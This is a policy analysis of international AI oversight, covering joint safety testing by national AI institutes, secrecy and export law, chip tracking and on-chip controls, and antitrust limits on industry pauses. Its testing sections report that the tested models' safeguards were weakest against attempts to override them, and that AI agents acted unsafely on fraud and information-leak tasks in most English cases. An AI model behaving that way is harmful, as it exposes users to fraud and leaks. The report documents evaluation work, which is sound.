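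Secrecy law can prevent companies and governments from sharing test results even if they want to. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. If a model correctly answered a question about warhead design, the answer could fall under the Act, and neither the company nor the testers could agree to release it. Governments that exchange classified material also usually forbid the recipient to pass it on without permission, so a result that the United States gave Britain would not automatically reach France or Kenya.

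### What the joint tests have done

The international network has run three joint tests, all with material that raised few of these problems. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first in November 2024, a "proof-of-concept" on a single model, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

The second exercise looked at whether safeguards hold in different languages. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models with public weights, in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override safeguards. The models usually behaved slightly less safely in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of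 the English results. Their safeguards were weakest against attempts to override them. Most of the results came from a single run in each language, so small differences mean little.

The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which can use software tools as well as answer questions. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which tested one closed model and one with public weights, using simulated tools. In English, the agents behaved safely in only about 40% of cases, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. The institutes also tried using AI models to grade the agents, but the AI graders disagreed with human graders in roughly 23% and 28% of cases. The AI graders' errors were large enough to hide many real differences between models.

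Britain led the cybersecurity part. Its institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on two public sets of hacking exercises, with 40 and 79 tasks. Doubling the text an agent could process on each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test environment affected 13% to 40% of the tasks that the agents failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

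The institutes did not name the models they tested, which made one result hard to check. The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found that Model E did worse when the testers increased the randomness of its answers, while Model F hardly changed. The British institute's summary reverses the two. The full report is probably right, because it also explains that other settings limited the randomness of Model F, but outsiders cannot rerun the test to confirm this.

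The participants said they wanted to improve methods more than to judge models, and they did improve them. But they used mostly public test questions, and in the cybersecurity part they used only models that anyone could download. No government had to show another an unreleased model or a classified finding. The United States, which helped lead the first test, does not appear among the participants in the other two. The exercises therefore show that the institutes can work together, but provide little evidence about whether they would trust one another with secrets.

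### Reluctant companies and government bans

A company's objection to outside testing and a government's ban on it need different remedies. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Showing it to a tester under a confidentiality agreement does not normally end its legal protection. The company's main worry is a leak, and drafters can reduce that risk by vetting testers, restricting their access and providing compensation.

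A company whose secrets leaked through an international testing body might have nobody to sue, because staff of international organisations usually have immunity from lawsuits over their official work. A treaty could waive that immunity for leaks or create a fund to compensate companies. Without either, a company would have more reason to refuse an international tester than a domestic one.

Companies may also use secrecy as an excuse to avoid tests that might reveal an embarrassing fault or delay a profitable release. One way to judge the objection is to offer terms that remove the stated risk. For example, vetted staff could test the model at the company's own offices and show the results only to the company and its government. A company that still refused would probably be protecting something other than its trade secrets. If so, a law could compel it to cooperate.

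A company's consent to outside testing doesn't help if its government forbids disclosure. The Trump administration, for example, blocked Britain's institute from getting early access to models, even from companies that had already worked with it. But the administration was claiming priority, which might only require Britain to wait a few weeks, while a classified finding could stay secret for decades.

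Export law can also be a barrier to outside testing. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration abandoned it that May, before companies had to comply. If the rule had survived, sending weights to a testing body abroad could have required American approval. European authorities might even order a developer to open a model that American authorities had ordered it to keep closed, and only an agreement between the two governments could resolve that conflict.

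### Testing without revealing everything

One proposal is to embed outside evaluators in a company for long periods. They can follow a model through training, read records in context and repeat a doubtful test, without the weights leaving the company. But Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who move between companies may carry know-how from one to another, even unintentionally. Evaluators who rely on the host for daily access may also hesitate to criticise it.

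Between rival states, an embedded evaluator resembles the resident inspector that governments fear in Coe and Vaynman's account. Each country could instead embed its own citizens and have them report to the international body in an agreed form. That would protect secrets better, but each side would again have to trust reports from people its rival chose. Managed access under the chemical weapons treaty is a compromise in which foreign inspectors enter but the host may shield unrelated secrets.

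Secure testing sites would reduce the need to trust individuals. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that such a test must examine the right model, protect both sides' secrets and measure what it is meant to measure. They suggest running it inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that runs only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's data. Comparing the tested model's code and weights with those the developer uses elsewhere could then confirm that the models are the same.

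Nuclear inspectors have tried a similar idea. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment to measure plutonium from weapons behind an "information barrier" and show only whether it met agreed criteria. They built working prototypes but never put the system into use. The criteria are harder to write for AI, because no measure of a model's ability to help with an attack is as settled as the mass of plutonium.

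Scher and Thiergart also warn that current chips may not withstand a well-equipped state trying to extract the secrets inside. Whether both sides can trust the hardware is part of the wider problem of verifying compute. Secure sites could be useful sooner for allies and companies, who face less determined opponents. Even with a perfectly secure site, the parties would still have to agree on who may see a dangerous test result.

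The network has mostly chosen to share methods instead of results, which avoids that question. It completed its first guidance on good testing practice in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose tests, compare results and bring out a model's full abilities, though the most useful methods for bringing out dangerous abilities are also the riskiest to share. Countries with their own access to a model can use the guidance at once, but those without access cannot run the tests and still have to rely on what the developer's government says about the model.

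Under the Paris declaration's promise to publish "non-sensitive findings", the shared repository could include the results of stress tests as well as the methods. But the text published by the Government of the Netherlands does not specify who decides what is sensitive, so a developer could simply call a bad result sensitive. Published scores also need enough detail to interpret. Canada's institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for which the plausible range is 74% to 89%, so a rival's score of 87% may reflect luck. With 1,000 questions the range would shrink to about 81% to 85%, but readers can calculate it only if they know the number of questions.

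Withholding a result can also reveal it. If an institute publishes its biological weapons results only when they are reassuring, anyone can infer that a missing result was alarming, including people looking for a dangerous model. To avoid this, the institute has to withhold all such results or publish a verdict of the same length every time. Allies could agree to share such verdicts among governments only, stating just whether each model exceeds an agreed level of danger. Rivals would find even that hard to accept, because each would learn what the other's best model can do.

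## Counting and inspecting computing power

An inspector can count chips without learning what any model can do, so many proposals for international oversight begin with compute instead of tests. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons for compute's appeal. Large training runs are hard to hide. Governments can keep advanced chips from a buyer much more easily than data or ideas. And regulators can count arithmetic operations, but they have no comparable unit for the risk in a dataset or a training method. The supply chain is also narrow. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation. TSMC in Taiwan dominated the most advanced production, and Samsung and Intel were the only other makers.

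One objection to regulating chips is that the rules can affect people who have never trained a frontier model, because Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, also supplies processors for hospital scanners, DNA sequencers and air-traffic systems. Another is that a few countries control the chip supply, and others fear that oversight will become a way to pressure them.

### Five kinds of oversight

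Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and sorted them into four levels of maturity: deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no new research), requiring research and development, and speculative. Ansari relied on published literature instead of testing hardware and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

| Measure | What it shows | Maturity | Who objects |
|---|---|---|---|
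| Chip registry | Who holds each chip | Near-term | Critics who fear that oppressive governments would misuse the list |
| Reports from cloud providers | Who rents large amounts of compute | Deployable now for usage records, near-term for identity checks | Privacy advocates, customers with confidential work |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software, R&D for tamper-resistant hardware | China, the US chip industry's trade association |
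| Data-centre inspection | How many chips a site holds, and whether they stay there | Deployable now | Governments that refuse foreign inspectors |
| Chips that attest to or limit their own use | What a chip has computed, or whether it may run at all | R&D or speculative | China, Nvidia, countries that import chips |

A registry would give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owner from the factory until its destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for nuclear material. Even a complete registry would not show what the chips are being used for. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because several sites can train one model together and the supply chain is easier to watch. Manufacturers could register chips before they leave the factory. For chips already sold, officials would have to rely on owners' declarations and then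 check in person.

Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, already log the type of chip, the hours and often the electricity used for billing purposes. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, they were to verify foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In one set of tests, software distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. Cloud records also don't cover chips that a company owns and runs itself.

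Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal covers more than about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that returns within 4 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 600 kilometres from the server. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server there. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, since networks add delays. Anyone who extracted the secret key could also answer from somewhere else. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

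The American chip industry long doubted that such checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors a tracking bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment. On 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets US officials check the identity and location of chips during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips,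 a small part of the millions Nvidia has sold.

Data-centre inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors could count the chips, install cameras to check that none are removed, and compare the site's electricity use with its declared work. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments allowed it. But visits take a lot of staff time and show only what is happening at the time, and letting inspectors in raises the same concerns about sovereignty and secrets as any other inspection.

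Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting" as a way to learn what the chips did between visits. The operator logs every chip's work, and inspectors rerun a sample of that work in a data centre that both sides trust. The inspectors then work out whether the unverified hours would be enough for a forbidden training run. No such data centre exists yet.

Chips could also keep their own records. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, already counts its operations, but the counters exist to help engineers find faults. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined opponent. Other designs would make a chip stop, or slow to 1% of its normal speed, unless an authority keeps renewing its licence. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, plus another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work began at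 the start of 2027, an agreement could start relying on them sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

### How many chips a training run needs

How accurate a chip count must be depends on how many chips a training run needs. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but training software rarely keeps chips fully busy. Assuming 40% of that speed, one chip completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.78 million seconds). Dividing the number of operations in a training run by that figure gives the number of chips needed to finish it in 90 days.

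| Size of the run | Chips needed for 90 days | Share of a national stock of one million |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,200 | 0.32% |
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 | 3.2% |
| 10²⁷ operations | 320,000 | 32% |

If a country had a million such chips and failed to declare 5% of them, the 50,000 hidden chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days, but would need about 19 months for a run of 10²⁷. To rule out a secret 10²⁶ run within 90 days, a registry would have to cover about 97% of the stock. A government could finish the same run in a year with 8,000 chips, or 0.8% of the total. The registry would also have to record the speed of each chip, because a run that needs 32,000 chips in the table would need only about 13,000 chips that were 2.5 times as fast.

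Inspectors can miss a forbidden run even when every chip is declared and none is missing. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, which is 3.2% of the hours available from a million chips over 90 days. If inspectors cannot explain 4% of those hours, they cannot rule out such a run.

These figures apply if the hidden chips work together as efficiently as chips in one large data centre. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, 50,000 chips would need 70 megawatts, which would be hard to hide at one site. Spreading them among ordinary buildings would attract less attention but slow the work. At half the efficiency, it would take 116 days instead of 58.

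Known chip smuggling is already large enough to matter for low compute thresholds. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a US prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and similar H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. Someone who owned all of them could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in 54 days, but a run of 10²⁶ would take about 18 months.

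People who know about hidden chips could help inspectors find them. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for many kinds of agreement. In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). An international body would need to protect informants in countries that may treat them as spies.

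### Who controls the chips

A device that reports on or limits a chip gives power to whoever controls the device. China raised this objection in 2025 over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market within American export limits. The United States restricted its sale in April and promised in mid-July to lift the restriction. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor security risks". The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking on exported chips and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature (TRT World, *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*, 2025).

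Nvidia immediately denied that its chips had back doors, and in August it rejected the idea of building such controls into chips at all. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that built-in controls would give hackers a single point to attack and would destroy trust in American technology. Its main precedent is the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read messages. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. Nvidia accepts software that customers choose and control, but compares a hardwired switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

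The regulator named no specific flaw, and its statement does not establish that the H20 had a back door. Ansari rates software location checks as within reach but hardware off-switches as still at the research stage, so by those ratings the regulator's claim that the technology is mature is half right. China may also have wanted to steer buyers towards its own chips. The dispute is still useful evidence about trust, because a proposal in Congress gave Beijing grounds to question chips that no American law yet required anyone to track.

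Nvidia's own distinction has become weaker since then. According to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, Fleet Intelligence is a small program on the customer's servers that sends data to a cloud service run by Nvidia, but it has no built-in GPS or remote off-switch. An off-switch is what Nvidia's critics in Beijing fear most. Some foreign companies must now install the software, which used to be optional.

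Congress is close to requiring location checks by law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track or take stock of advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by 3 December 2026 congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose approval they needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on the final text of this one.

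The Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate the rental of chips abroad, passed the House in January but stalled in the Senate, according to Morales (2026), in *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. The department has already begun to restrict such rentals under its own rules.

These bills give China some reason to expect that tracking will lead to further control. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate bill would also give officials a year to study protection against tampering and ways to verify what a chip is computing, and would then let them make such features compulsory. In a House Foreign Affairs Committee release of March 2026, the chairman of the House's China committee welcomed the bill as a way of "denying our adversaries access to computing power". An international body would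 be asking China to accept, for safety, a technology that American lawmakers promote as a way to restrict China's computing power.

A treaty could make the checks mutual by requiring Chinese manufacturers to put the same devices on their chips and letting foreign officials check American data centres. None of the three American bills includes such provisions.

### Countries without chips

Countries with few chips of their own worry that the countries that have them will write the rules. Gomes cites a 2024 study by Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins, who found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. China and the United States together had 49 of the cloud regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. The researchers divided the world into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training, a "Compute South" with chips suited only to running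 finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. According to Epoch AI figures that Gomes also cites, the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China has about 15%.

In January 2025 the Biden administration gave these countries a concrete reason to worry. Its AI export rule, which would also have required licences for model weights, sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained almost shut out. Most other countries, including India, Switzerland and Poland, faced a national limit of about 50,000 H100-class chips through 2027, with separate allowances for approved companies. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), these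 companies would also have needed extensive security measures from 2026 to run export-controlled models in the middle tier.

In the worked example, 50,000 chips complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 58 days, so the limit would still have let a middle-tier country train a large model if it had pooled all its chips. But its hospitals, universities and companies would have had to share one allowance, which Washington could change without asking them. Fortune (2025) noted that the rule took effect immediately, with comments to follow, and that Trump might like to use licences as leverage in other negotiations. His administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, which removed the tiers but also showed importers how quickly their access could change after an American election.

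A similar shock followed in November 2026, after the Commerce Department tightened its rules. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. The restrictions responded to a real problem, since Bloomberg had found Nvidia's Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre, and the server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally shipped the machines to a customer in Malaysia. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Nvidia to disclose which companies were buying its chips.

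His request suggests that some importing countries object less to a registry itself than to Americans being the only ones who can read it. An international registry could serve them better than the present arrangement, because each member could see what companies had brought into its territory and challenge mistaken suspicions. It would not give them more chips. The Center for AI Safety, an American group that supports the Chip Security Act, argues that reliable location checks would allow more exports, because officials would no longer have to choose between broad bans and widespread smuggling. That is plausible, but importers would have to trust Washington to allow those exports.

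Oversight is also easier when only a few countries hold enough chips for a frontier training run, because inspectors have fewer places to visit. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls reduce the number of governments that must take part. But this concentration is awkward for supporters of a treaty, because it looks like permanent exclusion to every other country. It also gives China another reason to build its own chip industry. If China succeeds, American control over the chip supply will become less useful for both safety and competition.

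Even allies that hold an important part of the supply chain have limited influence. Under the Match Act, the US government would first negotiate with countries such as the Netherlands and Japan, then impose its limits on their companies' equipment if necessary. American officials who resist the extraterritorial reach of European AI rules would then be extending US rules to ASML, Europe's most valuable chip supplier, which expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China.

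### Lawful users

Monitoring compute would affect many people who do nothing dangerous. Ansari cites the researchers Lennart Heim, Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield, who warn that intrusive measures could infringe civil liberties. Logs of computing work can expose a company's plans or a person's private affairs. A government could use these logs against opponents or deny compute to groups it dislikes.

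How many people monitoring affects depends mostly on what the monitors collect. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each chip, the 69 million chip-hours in a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $139 million. If the reporting threshold were a tenth of that amount, providers would report only customers who had spent nearly $14 million or more. Providers already count chip-hours for billing, so reports based on those totals would leave almost all ordinary users unaffected, and no one would need to look at their data or code.

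Trying to identify the kind of work affects more people. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would correctly flag 95 training jobs but also flag 495 others, so about five out of six flagged jobs would not be AI training. Officials could reduce the number of false flags by looking only at very large jobs.

Customers can also split their computing among several providers, each of which sees only part of the total. To add up the parts, providers would have to share customers' identities and usage with each other or with a central body. That would close a serious gap in the count but create the kind of central record that civil-liberties advocates fear. The internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller, whom Ansari treats as the strongest sceptic, argues that AI compute is just distributed computing, and that governing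 it would require total control over computers in general. His argument goes too far for rules that cover only runs costing many millions of dollars, but it becomes more persuasive if cheaper training forces officials to lower the threshold.

### Hardware that protects secrets

Petrie and colleagues propose a technical answer to much of this. They would put each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, which checks what goes in and out and signs statements about it. The devices could combine their records into a single claim, for example that a model used less than an agreed amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the secret keys. Anyone could examine the design, so rival governments that cannot agree on a trusted third party could rely on the hardware instead.

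Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but concede that early versions may be less secure and support only simpler rules. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. Ansari is more cautious. The published protections for work on Nvidia's chips did not yet cover training across many chips at once, and large laboratories could break into individual devices. Opening thousands of chips one by one would be too expensive even for a state. A hidden flaw added during design or manufacture is a bigger danger because it would affect every chip. An open design is not enough to reassure a buyer, who must also be sure that the factory followed it.

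If these problems were solved, the hardware would resolve much of the privacy objection, because a regulator could learn only that a run stayed below the limit. It would do less to resolve objections about control, because somebody has to decide what the devices check and whether they can stop a chip. Petrie and colleagues allow for different parties to make those decisions, from the chip's owner to a group of governments. If every government in the group had to approve a large run, each could veto the others' research, and if a majority were enough, the United States or China could be outvoted.

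Leaving out the off-switch would not necessarily limit the devices to reporting, so it might not avoid this choice. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the second processor could block the chip unless the owner installs an update at regular intervals, for instance every three months. Whoever signs the updates could then stop the chips by withholding them. A design that only reports would have to let chips keep running on old software, which would make them somewhat less secure.

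Ansari concludes that the mechanisms with the strongest verification and enforcement also provoke the strongest political objections, and that better engineering alone cannot resolve the conflict. This is convincing for remote shutdown. The IAEA cannot shut down a member's reactor remotely, and few governments would have joined if it could. The conclusion is less convincing for verification alone, because a device that reveals one agreed fact could be easier to accept than on-site foreign inspectors. Mechanisms that use little technology can also provoke objections. Export controls rely mostly on paperwork, but they have caused more distrust than any device in Ansari's survey.

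The sealed hardware could also give countries without chips wider access to powerful models in return. A developer could let another state run a model privately on approved devices, with a guarantee that the state could not copy the model or remove its safeguards. The supplier would still decide who gets the devices and the next model.

Any agreement in the next few years would have to rely on registries, power records and site visits. Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often replace the missing technology. The two sides could begin by counting the chips at a few declared sites in each country. This would miss hidden stocks, but it would not give either side the remote control over chips that China objected to in the H20 dispute.

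## Antitrust risk for firms that cooperate

Companies could begin much of an international body's work before any government signs a treaty. They could warn each other about dangerous behaviour, test one another's models and agree to hold back a risky release. But antitrust law (called competition law in Europe) limits what competitors like these may agree to do. In September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies publicly endorsed a slower pace of development, and four of their customers sued within a week.

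### What the law prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute since 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business deal restrains someone's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They also require proof of an agreement, so a company that delays a model entirely on its own does not violate section 1, even if the delay harms its customers.

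Under the per se rule, some agreements between competitors are illegal whatever their purpose or effect. Fixing prices, dividing up markets and restricting output are the standard examples. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which weighs their harms and benefits to competition. As the Supreme Court described the test in 2018, the plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The companies must then show a benefit, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can still win by proving that the companies could have achieved it with less harm.

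The choice between the two tests often decides the case. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement to slow AI development if a court classes it as a "naked" restriction of output, meaning one whose only purpose is to restrict output. Customers who sue and win can collect three times their losses, and can demand the full amount from any one of the companies.

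Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and looser forms of coordination whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Its examples include limits on "technical development, or investment", a description that fits a joint slowdown of AI fairly well. Companies can defend any agreement by proving that it improves products or promotes technical progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that every restriction is indispensable and that substantial competition remains. This defence rarely works when the object of the agreement is to restrict competition. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. American companies are also liable if their agreement affects the European market, and a waiver from the US government would not protect them from that liability.

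### Safety and pollution in earlier cases

The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so courts could not consider whether engineering would be safer without it.

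Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, expects the same answer if AI companies argue that competition itself is too dangerous for their industry. He sees some room for the reply that AI's risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any sale. But that reply fits the rule of reason badly, because courts applying it look for benefits to competition, and people whose computers an escaped agent damages may never have bought the model. A better argument is that the engineers' rule applied to every project, simple or complex, and suppressed price competition, while a delay that covers only models that have failed a published test is much more closely tied to its purpose.

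In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the carmakers' trade association and the four largest American manufacturers. It alleged that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls, and had jointly chosen the dates for fitting them. The companies had presented their arrangement as cooperation on a public problem. They settled that autumn without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the charge. An agreement among AI companies to delay releases would look similar, since competitors would again be deciding together when a technology reached the public. One difference is that AI companies would be delaying a product that might do harm, rather than a safeguard, as the carmakers allegedly did.

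The European Commission's 2021 decision on diesel emissions shows where lawful cooperation ends. For over five years, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held technical meetings about AdBlue, a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust. They agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and they assured each other that none would clean its exhaust better than the law required, although all had the technology to do so. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total but did not fine Daimler, which had reported the cartel. It had never before punished a cartel that concerned technical development alone. It also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a standard filler neck, discussions of the fluid's quality and shared software to control the dose.

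By analogy, AI companies could share a testing tool in Europe but could not agree that nobody would test more than the law requires.

### Five forms of cooperation

The classifications below are judgments about how courts would probably treat each arrangement, since no court has ruled on any of them for AI.

| Arrangement | Likely treatment in the United States | Main danger under American or European law |
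|---|---|---|
| Sharing vulnerabilities | Rule of reason, low risk | Discussions spread to prices, customers or release plans |
| Common test methods | Rule of reason, low risk if any company can take part | Large companies write tests that shut out a rival |
| Testing each other's models | Rule of reason, low risk for released models | Testers learn a rival's plans from an unreleased one |
| Joint release delays | Disputed, possibly illegal per se | Customers wait longer for better products |
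| A joint cap on training | Probably illegal per se | Companies directly limit technical development |

A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit, such as a way to get past a model's safeguards. Companies can describe one without revealing their prices or when they will release their next model. Shared tests are also easy to defend, because buyers can use the results to compare products.

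In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had released, with some safeguards relaxed, and they published the results in August. Neither company promised to delay or change anything. No antitrust authority is known to have objected, but that does not amount to clearance.

The antitrust risk of a joint pause depends on how firmly the companies commit to it. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models until somebody has investigated and dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal promise to pause could be illegal per se. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract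 with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

He also points out that a pause works better with commitments, notification, verification and penalties for defectors. Each company needs that assurance before it will slow down, but he notes that all four measures help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

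A short delay might survive an antitrust challenge as part of a larger collaboration. If two companies test each other's unreleased models and each agrees to wait 14 days for the results, the delay supports the testing, and a court could apply the rule of reason to the whole project. An agreement to cap training supports no such joint project. According to Holland & Knight, the coordination that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in September included limits on training compute, on the nature of training runs and on the use of AI to improve AI. The law firm says a court would view a promise to slow down collectively very differently from joint investment in safety research by companies that still set their own timetables.

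### What changes when a government is involved

If Congress ordered every developer to stop at a specified level of capability, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because companies that obey a binding law have not conspired. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely to happen soon. An AI treaty would have the same effect once an American statute put the treaty's limits into force. But if Congress merely told the companies to agree on a limit among themselves, they would have to persuade a court that Congress had also meant to displace antitrust law, and courts are reluctant to infer that.

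European law also shields companies from liability for conduct that national law forces on them, but not for conduct that the government merely encourages. The Commission's 2023 guidelines go further for treaties, accepting agreements whose sole aim is to comply with precise requirements in a binding international treaty that a member state has failed to enforce fully. But the Commission had matters such as child labour and tropical timber in mind, so companies could not be sure that it would treat a limit on AI training the same way.

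An international body that only recommends a delay gives companies much less protection. In the 1930s large American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and defended this by arguing that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' approval gave no immunity without authorisation from Congress. By the same reasoning, a company could not defend a joint slowdown by pointing to the Paris Call, or to President Trump's signature on the White House accord.

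Each company may still follow a recommendation on its own, but the legal danger begins when companies contact each other to make sure that all will comply. An international body could reduce the need for such contact by checking compliance itself and publishing the results, which would give each company some assurance that its rivals are complying.

A foreign government's order can also be a defence in American courts. In 2005, American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing export prices. China's commerce ministry told the court that it had required the companies to coordinate, but a jury found against them in 2013. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that judges should consider such a statement respectfully but need not accept it, and in 2021 an appeals court ordered the case dismissed because Chinese law had required the conduct. A Chinese developer that paused on its government's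 orders might therefore escape liability in the United States, but an American competitor that agreed to match the pause would have no such order to rely on. A European order to withhold a model in Europe would also be a weak defence for a joint decision to withhold it in America.

Companies may jointly ask for a law, even one that would restrict competition, because American courts protect joint petitions to government. Campaigning for a treaty is therefore much safer than making a private agreement on the same terms. Even the customers who sued in September do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for AI regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

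### The liability of the body itself

A private standards body can be liable for what its volunteers do. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a safety code for boilers that many governments have written into law. In the early 1970s an executive of the leading maker of a safety device sat on one of the society's committees. He helped draft a question about a competing device from a small company, Hydrolevel, and the committee's chairman answered it in a way that made the device seem unsafe. The leading company's sales staff then showed customers the answer. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable for damages because its officers had appeared to speak with its authority, even though the society had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it.

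A private institute that certified AI models would face the same danger if staff on loan from one developer judged another's product. It could reduce the risk by barring companies from decisions about competitors, offering appeals and publishing its reasons. Congress has also limited the damages for standards bodies that notify the authorities of their work, but the limit does not cover the companies on their committees.

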